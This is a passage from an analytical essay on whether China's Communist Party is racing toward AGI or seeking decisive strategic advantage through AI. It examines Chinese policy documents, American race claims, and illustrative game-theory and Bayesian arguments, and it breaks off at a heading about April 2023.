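# Is the Chinese Communist Party seeking decisive strategic advantage through artificial intelligence?

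## What would count as seeking decisive strategic advantage

China has had a national policy on artificial intelligence since at least 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a development plan. The Chinese Communist Party directs that policy, as it directs the government and the armed forces. Many American officials, commentators and AI executives say that the Party is racing to build AI that surpasses human intelligence and that it means to dominate the world with it. Other specialists think the government wants to spread AI through its economy and stop depending on American chips. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement is about what "racing" and "dominate" mean, and about how to interpret the many documents that China's political system publishes with little explanation.

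### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that estimates have fallen quickly since then, with many now expecting AGI within a decade and a few holding that it already exists. There is no agreed test for AGI, so it is unclear what would count as being first to reach it. The term "superintelligence" has become less clear too, because since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

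The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) repeats that wording and adds a stricter version, in which the holder can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents. A critic notes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that the contestants in Bostrom's argument include governments as well as computers. The term therefore fits a state that controls a powerful AI.

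Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. For example, China and the United States can already do each other terrible damage with nuclear weapons, but neither dominates the other.

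Against a nuclear-armed rival, a military advantage is decisive only if it overcomes the rival's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says AI could produce a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a rival's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones. Either would bring sweeping advantages but leave the rival's deterrent intact. The paper distinguishes these from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that to give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. A Chinese plan to improve its drones or hacking is therefore not, by itself, a plan for decisive strategic advantage.

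### From a lead in AI to domination

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the argument that AI could confer such an advantage. In this argument, AI systems eventually do most or all AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. AI may also ease the shortage of compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) by designing faster chips. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, and the leader's advantage over its rivals grows. The leader uses these systems for coordinated drone swarms, missile defences, automated factories and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then disarm or coerce its rivals, shut down their AI programmes and keep its position permanently. The argument assumes that the leader can control its AI systems.

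A lead of a few months matters more when AI progress is faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that capability doubles every six months and a rival trails by six months. The leader is then twice as capable, an advantage the rival can probably withstand. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month and the rival still trails by six, the leader becomes 64 times as capable. This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues cite, claims that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid "intelligence explosion".

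Every step is open to doubt. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues review think espionage would make any lead short-lived, because spies could steal the leader's methods. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect submarines, mobile launchers and the rest of a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Adoption also takes time, since even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

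A project may also start too small to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), participants considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even if the project's productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. This objection applies less to China than to a start-up, because China starts from a vastly larger base. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability, especially surprising ones, could produce a decisive advantage. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

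Whether Chinese leaders believe the argument matters more for judging the Party's intentions than whether it is true. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion have a strong reason to stake the country on reaching AGI a few months early, even if they are mistaken, while those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have little reason to. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it, which may also be true in Beijing.

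### Three aims

Beijing could want to lead in AI by having the best industry, the widest use, the strongest researchers or some mix of these. It could want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence before anyone else. Or it could want to use such AI to gain decisive strategic advantage. A state seeking that advantage would need a lead in AI and would probably need to reach AGI first. But evidence that China wants to lead in AI is not evidence that it is racing to build AGI, and racing to build AGI would not prove that it seeks decisive strategic advantage.

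Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also distinguish having an AI lead from turning it into a decisive advantage. They list turning the lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for a hypothetical American national project, alongside staying ahead of other countries, avoiding war and not losing control of the AI.

A government can seek to lead in a technology without seeking to dominate the world with it, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. The United States set out to build the bomb before Germany could, succeeded, and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of 1949. It did not use those four years to conquer the world. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion thought that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more before Moscow recovered. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union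 had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. An observer who discovered the secret American laboratories in 1944 would have been right to conclude that Washington wanted the weapon first, but wrong to conclude that it had a plan for world domination. Seeking to lead in AI is even weaker evidence of such a plan, because the bomb was purely a weapon, while a government can also want AI for hospitals, tax collection and export earnings.

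A country can also race towards AGI out of fear. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* in 2025 that Chinese leaders have an "increasing sense" that the United States intends to race towards AGI and gain decisive strategic advantage over China. If he is right, a Chinese push for AGI could be an attempt to deny the United States that advantage.

### How Chinese policy is made and read

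The Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen members under Xi Jinping, holds two kinds of gatherings that foreign reports often confuse. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of the Politburo's work in 2025, describes roughly monthly meetings to discuss policy proposals and progress, and periodic study sessions at which experts brief the members. On 25 April 2025 the members met to discuss the economy, a few weeks after new American tariffs, and also held a study session on AI.

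*CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) says that a study session lasts about two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 of concluding remarks, usually by the general secretary. The Party's Central Policy Research Office picks the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, and preparation can take months. Xi has increasingly used the sessions to push his own policy ideas. The sessions inform the members, but *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* notes that they also send signals to lower-level officials, and Triolo adds that they send signals to industry as well. A session on AI therefore shows that Xi wants the bureaucracy to attend to AI, but it does not allocate a budget.

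Decisions go through a longer process, as the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, illustrates. In July 2025 the Politburo announced that the Central Committee, the larger body from which its members come, would consider the plan in October. In September, according to Takshashila Institution, the Politburo heard a report on opinions gathered inside and outside the Party, then sent a revised draft of the recommendations to the Central Committee. Government drafters turn such recommendations into a full plan, which the National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts the following spring.

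The State Council's documents rank below the plan. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains that a State Council "notice" goes to every level of government as a policy directive, while an "opinion" sets overarching goals and offers "suggestions" for how lower-level organisations should carry them out. These suggestions carry more force than the word implies. The State Council addressed its 2025 opinion on AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, to all provincial governments and ministries, which are expected to respond with plans of their own.

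| Text | Who issues it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Party Congress | Outgoing Central Committee, every five years | Sets the Party's line; few specifics |
| Recommendations for a five-year plan | Central Committee | Commit the Party; government drafters follow them |
| National law | National People's Congress | Binds, with the highest legal force |
| Five-year plan | National People's Congress | Sets priorities and targets, only some of them mandatory |
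| Opinion or notice | State Council, sometimes jointly with the Central Committee | Directs provinces and ministries; leaves much of the method to them |
| Ministry rules and plans | Ministries and commissions | Rules bind in the ministry's field; plans steer |
| Provincial and city measures | Local governments | Commit local money, land and compute |
| Account of a Politburo meeting | Official media | Gives the authoritative line |
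| Account of a study session | Official media | Signals preferences; decides nothing |
| Commentary in Party newspapers | *People's Daily*, *Economic Daily* and others | Explains the line; binds nobody |

A Party Congress report is not a law, but it carries great political weight. Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* calls it arguably the most important of all Party documents.

The wording of a government document matters as much as which body issued it. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collected 337,038 central government documents from 1949 to 2023 and sorted their paragraphs by the signal each sends to officials. Some paragraphs prohibit an activity, and some press officials to meet a target at any cost. Others authorise, invite flexible experiment, or are deliberately ambiguous so that local governments can work out an answer. Text in which the government "encourages,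 supports, and steers" an activity counts as authorising, so a plan that encourages research on general AI permits officials to pursue it but doesn't require them to. One would expect the plan for a crash programme to use the language of obligation and to make somebody's career depend on the result.

Officials lower in this hierarchy quickly adopt their leaders' phrases. Xi said in April 2025 that "new quality productive forces", his slogan for growth driven by technology, must have a more prominent place in the coming plan, and Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* reports that lower-level officials were soon linking the two. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting called for attention to general AI. Within weeks, the city of Beijing issued measures to pool compute for developers of large models, supply them with data and support research on algorithms, as Heide recounts in *Beijing Policy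 Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The city's measures are better evidence than the phrase itself because they committed resources.

They are weaker evidence of what the Politburo meant. Sun and colleagues point out that each level of government interprets central directives as it passes them on, and a city with many AI companies has its own reasons to interpret them generously.

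Experts disagree even about a single text, the official account of the April 2025 study session. Kristy Loke wrote in DigiChina's collection that China thinks it can win through adoption and sees no need to race towards AGI. Triolo summed up the account as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that it did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but warned that it gave only one brief glimpse of the Party's thinking.

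### The two meanings of *tongyong rengong zhineng*

The Chinese term that causes most of the confusion is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, as opposed to special-purpose. The full term can mean either AGI, the human-level AI that Silicon Valley forecasts, or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks where older software handled one. Heide notes that translators choose according to context. The state-run *Economic Daily* has defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is more than a chatbot needs, but the definition does not mention human-level performance.

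William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two Georgetown analysts who have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, think the Chinese phrase clearly means AGI. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they say the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI, and that Chinese authors commonly put "AGI" in brackets after it. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* applies this reading to the State Council's 2017 plan, which lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* disagrees, arguing that "general-purpose" is the better translation and that the phrase doesn't imply a machine better than people at every cognitive task.

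Hannas and Chang make a strong case that researchers use the term to mean AGI, since researchers coined it and gloss it in English. Their evidence is weaker for a committee of officials who may have met the phrase in a briefing about ChatGPT. It is safest to judge each text separately. A text that prints "AGI", describes human-level ability, or sets the goal apart from today's large models probably means AGI. One that lists the term among applications and industrial products probably means general-purpose AI. Often the text doesn't settle the question, and when it doesn't, neither side should count it as evidence. Even where the term clearly means AGI, it shows only that Beijing wants the technology, not that it wants to get it first.

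### What each aim predicts

Evidence about the Party's aims comes from its statements, its funding and organisation, its behaviour, and signs of secret programmes. The evidence we should expect of each kind depends on which of the definitions above we use.

| Evidence | Leading in AI | Reaching AGI first | Gaining decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Goals for industry, adoption and self-reliance | AGI as a named goal, with a deadline or a rival to beat | Doctrine for overpowering rivals with superintelligence, or deliberate silence |
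| Money and organisation | Funds spread over many firms, regions and uses | Compute and talent concentrated in a few frontier projects | Frontier projects tied to cyber forces, missile defence and arms production |
| Behaviour | Wide release and export of models | Training ahead of sales; best models and methods held back | Work to defeat nuclear retaliation and to halt rivals' AI programmes |
| Secret programmes | Ordinary commercial and military secrecy | Hidden data centres; researchers who stop publishing | The same, with hidden weapons work that uses the results |

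Much of what China does is consistent with any of the aims it might have. A state would want its own advanced chips whether it hoped to sell AI tractors or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a chip subsidy is weak evidence of which aim it has. Observations are more useful when one aim makes them likely and another makes them unlikely. Rendall and colleagues offer two. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

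That qualification raises an obvious objection, which is that a government with such a plan would hardly announce it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the objection is worth. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let the starting probability that Beijing secretly seeks decisive strategic advantage be 20%. If it does, let the chance of public silence on the subject be 50%, because a system that governs by passing slogans downward has trouble mobilising anyone without talking. If it does not, let the chance of silence be 90%, the remainder covering bluster and loose talk. Out of 100 imagined cases, 20 have the secret aim and 10 of those are silent; 80 do not have it and 72 of those are silent. Silence therefore leaves 10 cases out of 82:

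0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.12

Beijing's silence lowers the probability of a secret aim from 20% to about 12%, so it is weak evidence against one. If Beijing had spoken openly of such an aim, the probability would have risen to about 56% using the same numbers.

The result depends on how likely a government is to stay silent if it is seeking decisive strategic advantage and how likely it is to do so if it isn't. People who disagree about China often disagree about these two probabilities. Someone who thinks a government seeking such an advantage would stay silent 85% of the time should lower their estimate only from 20% to 19%. If they also think a government not seeking it would discuss superintelligence freely, and so stay silent only 60% of the time, they should raise their estimate to 26%. Silence in ten documents should not be counted as ten independent observations,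 because a single decision to keep quiet would explain all ten. Counting it that way with the original numbers would push the probability below 0.1%, which is absurd.

Physical traces are harder to suppress than speech, because even a hidden programme would need chips, electricity and researchers. Barnett and Scher judge that rival states can probably see a good deal of each other's frontier work now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

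## The American claim that China is racing to AGI

The idea of an AGI race with China entered American politics largely through two 2024 documents. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June, and in November a commission that advises Congress called for a national programme to reach AGI first. Officials, legislators and AI executives have since repeated the claim, but they accuse Beijing of wanting different things.

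Testing the claim requires a definition of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if the main motive behind its AI policy is to speed up its own work and so reach AGI before others. Such a country will avoid rules that hold back its developers and will try to slow down its rivals. Under this definition, a country that builds AI as fast as it can for its factories and hospitals is competing but not racing to AGI.

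### Aschenbrenner and the AI companies

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence would overcome even a nuclear deterrent, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He therefore wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it to make AI safe. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on the spread of superintelligence.

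Aschenbrenner presents China as a serious contender in this argument. In June 2024 he wrote that the picture could look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote in a footnote. He was forecasting a Chinese race for AGI and warning that China could do well in it, not reporting that one had begun.

The heads of AI companies have made similar arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei has also written that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage", and he hopes for an "eternal 1991". These arguments concern what America and its allies should do with a lead, but an essay on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz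 makes a claim about Beijing's aims. It claims that China's leaders see AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop" and that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese "global AI dominance". But a government can watch its own citizens without AGI or a lead over the United States, so surveillance is poor evidence that it wants to dominate anyone else.

All of these people stand to gain if Washington believes them. OpenAI has argued that rules on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in AI companies, and Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund named after his essay. Their claims could still be true, and Rendall and colleagues allow that some people who promote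 the race story probably believe it. But their word should not count for much without evidence from China.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. Its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI and acquire it. The report defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

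That recommendation to Washington does not establish what Beijing is building. A year earlier, in its 2023 report, the Commission had found that China was putting "unprecedented" resources into modernising its armed forces. SpaceNews reported that AI was among the priorities, along with missiles, space and undersea warfare, and that the commissioners expected long-term "strategic and systemic competition". This supports the view that China wants to lead in military AI. It does not show whether Beijing is seeking AGI, because a government that wanted only better targeting software would spend in much the same way.

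The original Manhattan Project also began with a guess about a rival. The Americans feared the German bomb programme, which was reasonable because nobody outside Germany could check its progress. Near the end of the war, Allied investigators found that the programme had never come close to producing a bomb.

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to the Commission within days in an essay titled *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*. Later, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open AI models by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own researchers, gave such critics some support. It separates AGI from "General AI", which it describes as China's term. According to the paper, AGI aims to rival human cognition, while General AI serves developmental goals such as raising manufacturing productivity. If the paper is right, the 2024 programme would have the United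 States race towards a goal that China is not pursuing. But the distinction is too sharp, because the Chinese phrase is presumably *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which researchers in China commonly use for AGI proper.

### What officials allege

Practically every congressional briefing mentions China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the plan aims for an AI industry worth $100 billion, which should create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Some American politicians cite the same deadline but describe the goal as domination, which goes further than becoming a world leader. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the Party seeks full AI domination by 2030, according to a paraphrase in *In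 Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group.

The American intelligence agencies were more careful. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A country could become the most influential AI power by selling the most widely used models, without reaching AGI first or being able to disarm anybody.

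Several members of Congress have made similar allegations. Quaggin's *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worried that China was eroding America's lead. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleged in November 2026 that Beijing promotes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, to make the world dependent on China.

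The Commission goes further when it writes about the Party's aims in general. In a passage of its 2025 report quoted in Infobae's *El Congreso de EEUU presentó un informe que describe todas las acciones* (2025), the commissioners described a long-term goal of displacing the United States as the dominant power in the Indo-Pacific and eventually the world, with regional hegemony in South-East Asia and the Pacific islands as a stepping stone. This comes close to alleging that China seeks world domination, but the means in that passage are economic and military, not AGI. Being the dominant power is also much less than having a decisive strategic advantage, since the United States, which the commissioners regard as the dominant power now, cannot disarm China.

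The Commission published its next report on 18 November 2026, days before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the commissioners found earlier summits had not reduced Beijing's efforts to weaken the United States and reshape the global order. They pointed to cyber operations against American infrastructure, influence campaigns that use AI, and steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027. These are serious charges of hostile intent, and China can do all of these things with the AI it already has.

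The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights" (everything from chips to trained models). That is an allegation that China wants to lead in AI and not depend on foreigners for it. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commissioners also found that Chinese chipmakers still trail and that China's armed forces want the best chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

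American officials thus have good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, and a separate argument that the Party wants to replace the United States as the leading power. To conclude that China is racing to AGI in pursuit of domination, they also need Aschenbrenner's theory of what superintelligence would do, and evidence that Beijing accepts it.

### The case that Americans built the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks evidence is missing for the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting geopolitical dominance. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term developmental goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.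 Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible, however, that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

In April 2026 he and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, published *When the chips are down*, a paper on technology firms as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they write that much of the lobbying for the race story comes from the technology industry. They compare this to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies are well placed to do this because they know far more than legislators about how close AGI might be and how good Chinese models are, and few people in Congress can check what they say.

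Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who specializes in Chinese industrial policy, testified to Moolenaar's committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". The RAND analysts found that discussion in Beijing was less abstract than in Washington and focused more on economic and industrial uses, but they added that China's leaders also want AI to strengthen the armed forces.

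A summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry. Those constraints make it harder to infer the Party's intentions from the developers' behaviour. If a chip shortage is keeping Chinese companies out of a contest for AGI, their behaviour reveals little about what the Party would want if chips were plentiful.

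Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they think a race could still begin. They also doubt that the US government is racing consistently, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, their paper is mainly about the dangers of a race, and its few sentences on Chinese conduct rely on other writers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it adds little independent evidence to his. In a footnote, they cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

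Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, even if entirely correct, is about who claims that China is racing to AGI. Americans could have invented the claim for selfish reasons and still have guessed right about Beijing. Refuting it requires examining Chinese policy itself.

The critics have interests too, although they have less money at stake than an AI company does. They fear that a race would lead companies and governments to neglect safety, and they want Washington to work with Beijing on it, a policy that is easier to defend if Beijing is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the October paper's three authors, had already argued against racing the year before.

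### Intentions and capabilities

Defenders of the American claim can reply that a closed regime's publications are not a reliable guide to its intentions. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Intentions can also change in a few months, while chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a cautious government should prepare for what China could do. RAND's analysts expected China to remain at least a close second in AI, and from that position it could decide to race next year, as Aschenbrenner suggested it might.

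This is sound advice on how to prepare, and it justifies guarding the secrets of American laboratories and watching Chinese data centres closely. But it is not evidence that China is racing. Anyone who uses this argument to dismiss reassuring Chinese documents cannot rely on alarming ones either, including China's 2030 goal, which is also a public text.

Estimates of capability can also be wrong. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. According to TRT World's *Dominance to dependence*, fear of the gap led to an intense acceleration of American programmes. On AI, the Commission itself reported in 2026 that China remains significantly behind in computing power. Judged by capability alone, China is a strong competitor but has less of the main resource that a race to AGI requires.

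### Can the claim make itself true?

Whether overestimating a rival is safer than underestimating it depends on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this with a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. They describe the game as they think supporters of racing see it, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They reject this picture, partly because racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner. A simple way to represent that objection is to swap two of their numbers, so that mutual restraint becomes better than winning a race alone. The payoffs below are for one country, and only their order matters in the paper.

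| Game | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
| If racing alone is also dangerous | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the supporters' version, racing pays 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it races. The United States should then race even if it knows that China isn't racing, so the claim about China does no work. In the other version the best choice depends on what the rival does, and the claim about China becomes crucial. Let *p* be the probability that the rival races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which is 3 − *p*. Racing is the better choice when

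3 − *p* > 4 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

The threshold of one third comes from invented payoffs, but whatever the exact figure, two countries that both prefer restraint will race if each thinks the other is likely enough to do so. American officials who announce that China is racing raise their own public's estimate of *p*. They may also raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will race, since the announcement usually comes with a promise to win. If China then speeds up, Americans will take it as proof that they were right, and it will be hard to tell afterwards what Beijing originally intended.

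Chinese analysts could quote many American statements about an AI race. The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Vice President JD Vance has called AI development an "arms race" with China, and the Commission has publicly called for a Manhattan Project. But the next sentence of the Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is far less than disarming every rival. An analyst in Beijing who read "dominance" as a plan for decisive strategic advantage would be going beyond the evidence, as some Americans do with China's 2030 goal.

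Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington should avoid provoking a race that China may not have joined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation and deterrence can influence the rival's choice.

A change in American rhetoric could have only a limited effect. American companies, including OpenAI and Meta, are openly trying to build superintelligence, and Chinese leaders can see this. If those leaders come to believe that superintelligence would leave China defenceless, these projects will give them a reason to race even if American officials stop talking about one.

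## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI, 2017 to 2025

Four official texts contain most of what China's top leaders have said in public about their aims for AI. They are a State Council plan from July 2017, the account of a Politburo study session in October 2018, one sentence from a Politburo meeting in April 2023, and the account of a second study session in April 2025. All four support the view that the leadership wants China to lead in AI. Only the 2023 sentence shows that the Politburo itself was interested in general AI, and specialists disagree about its meaning.

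### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's stated purpose is to build a first-mover advantage (先发优势) in AI and speed up China's rise as a global power in science and technology (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The plan sets goals for three dates.

| By | General goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
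|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and use; become the "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets imply that the core industry would grow by about 20% a year through the 2020s. The related industries would be ten times the size of the core industry by 2030, so the planners expected most of the gain to come from spreading AI through the rest of the economy. One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time, more than the $100 billion given in RAND's account of the plan.

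Xi (2026) said in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, a speech he gave in Shanghai in July, that the core industries of China's "intelligent economy" had already passed one trillion yuan. If he was counting the same companies as planners did in 2017, China reached its 2030 target four years early. It did so without dominating other countries, which shows that the target has little to do with domination.

The Chinese phrase for the innovation centre, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, is less exclusive than it sounds in English. *Zhuyao* (主要) means main or major, and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world centre of AI innovation" would also be a fair translation. Even the stronger version describes a place where much of the important research happens, as Silicon Valley has long been for software. The State Council's goals for 2030 were major breakthroughs, influence on international research, a competitive industry, several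 leading training centres, and better laws and ethical rules. It set no date for AGI, and it described the whole 2030 goal as a foundation for becoming a leading innovator and an economic power. Representative Moolenaar attributed to the Party the goal of "Full AI domination by 2030", which is not a fair summary of these aims.

In the plan, the State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to seize the strategic initiative and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It gave priority to basic research that might change the whole field. Governments write in similar terms about semiconductors and electric cars, so these passages don't show that the State Council was pursuing AGI, though they are consistent with it. In *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Wang Zhigang, a vice minister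 of science and technology, told the press that the plan was a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

Defence appears throughout the document but is not its first priority. The State Council wanted to integrate AI deeply with "the economy, society and national defense", in that order, and its list of uses for 2025 puts defence after manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture. Civil-military integration is still one of the plan's six main tasks, and it includes AI for command decisions, war games and equipment. The planners also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results with each other. This is good evidence that Beijing wanted AI in its armed forces from the start, but these aims are far more limited than a plan to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent.

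### The first study session, October 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, where the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured. Xi told the members that developing AI faster was 赢得全球科技竞争主动权的重要战略抓手, an important strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technology competition. He also called it a strategic resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. CCTV's *新思想引领新征程丨人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster on Xi's thinking about AI, still opens with Xi's words from the session.

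International competition came first in that sentence and the economy second. "The initiative" (主动权), a term the Party uses often, means being able to choose one's own moves instead of reacting to someone else's. Xi also wanted China to keep the key technologies in its own hands, and he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, a formula he and his officials have repeated since.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a debate between two invented speakers, partly about how seriously to take such statements. The Believer insists that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it. The Believer quotes another of Xi's remarks from 2018, that AI would have a profound impact on the "international political and economic landscape", and stresses that Xi said this years before ChatGPT. The Skeptic replies that Beijing's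 priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. Its much-publicized AI "megaproject" received only about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects.

The Skeptic has the stronger argument here. A leader may sincerely believe that AI will reshape world politics without being particularly interested in AGI, since better factories and drones could do that too. And $300 million would be a small sum for a state that thought the contest would decide its future.

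### One sentence in April 2023

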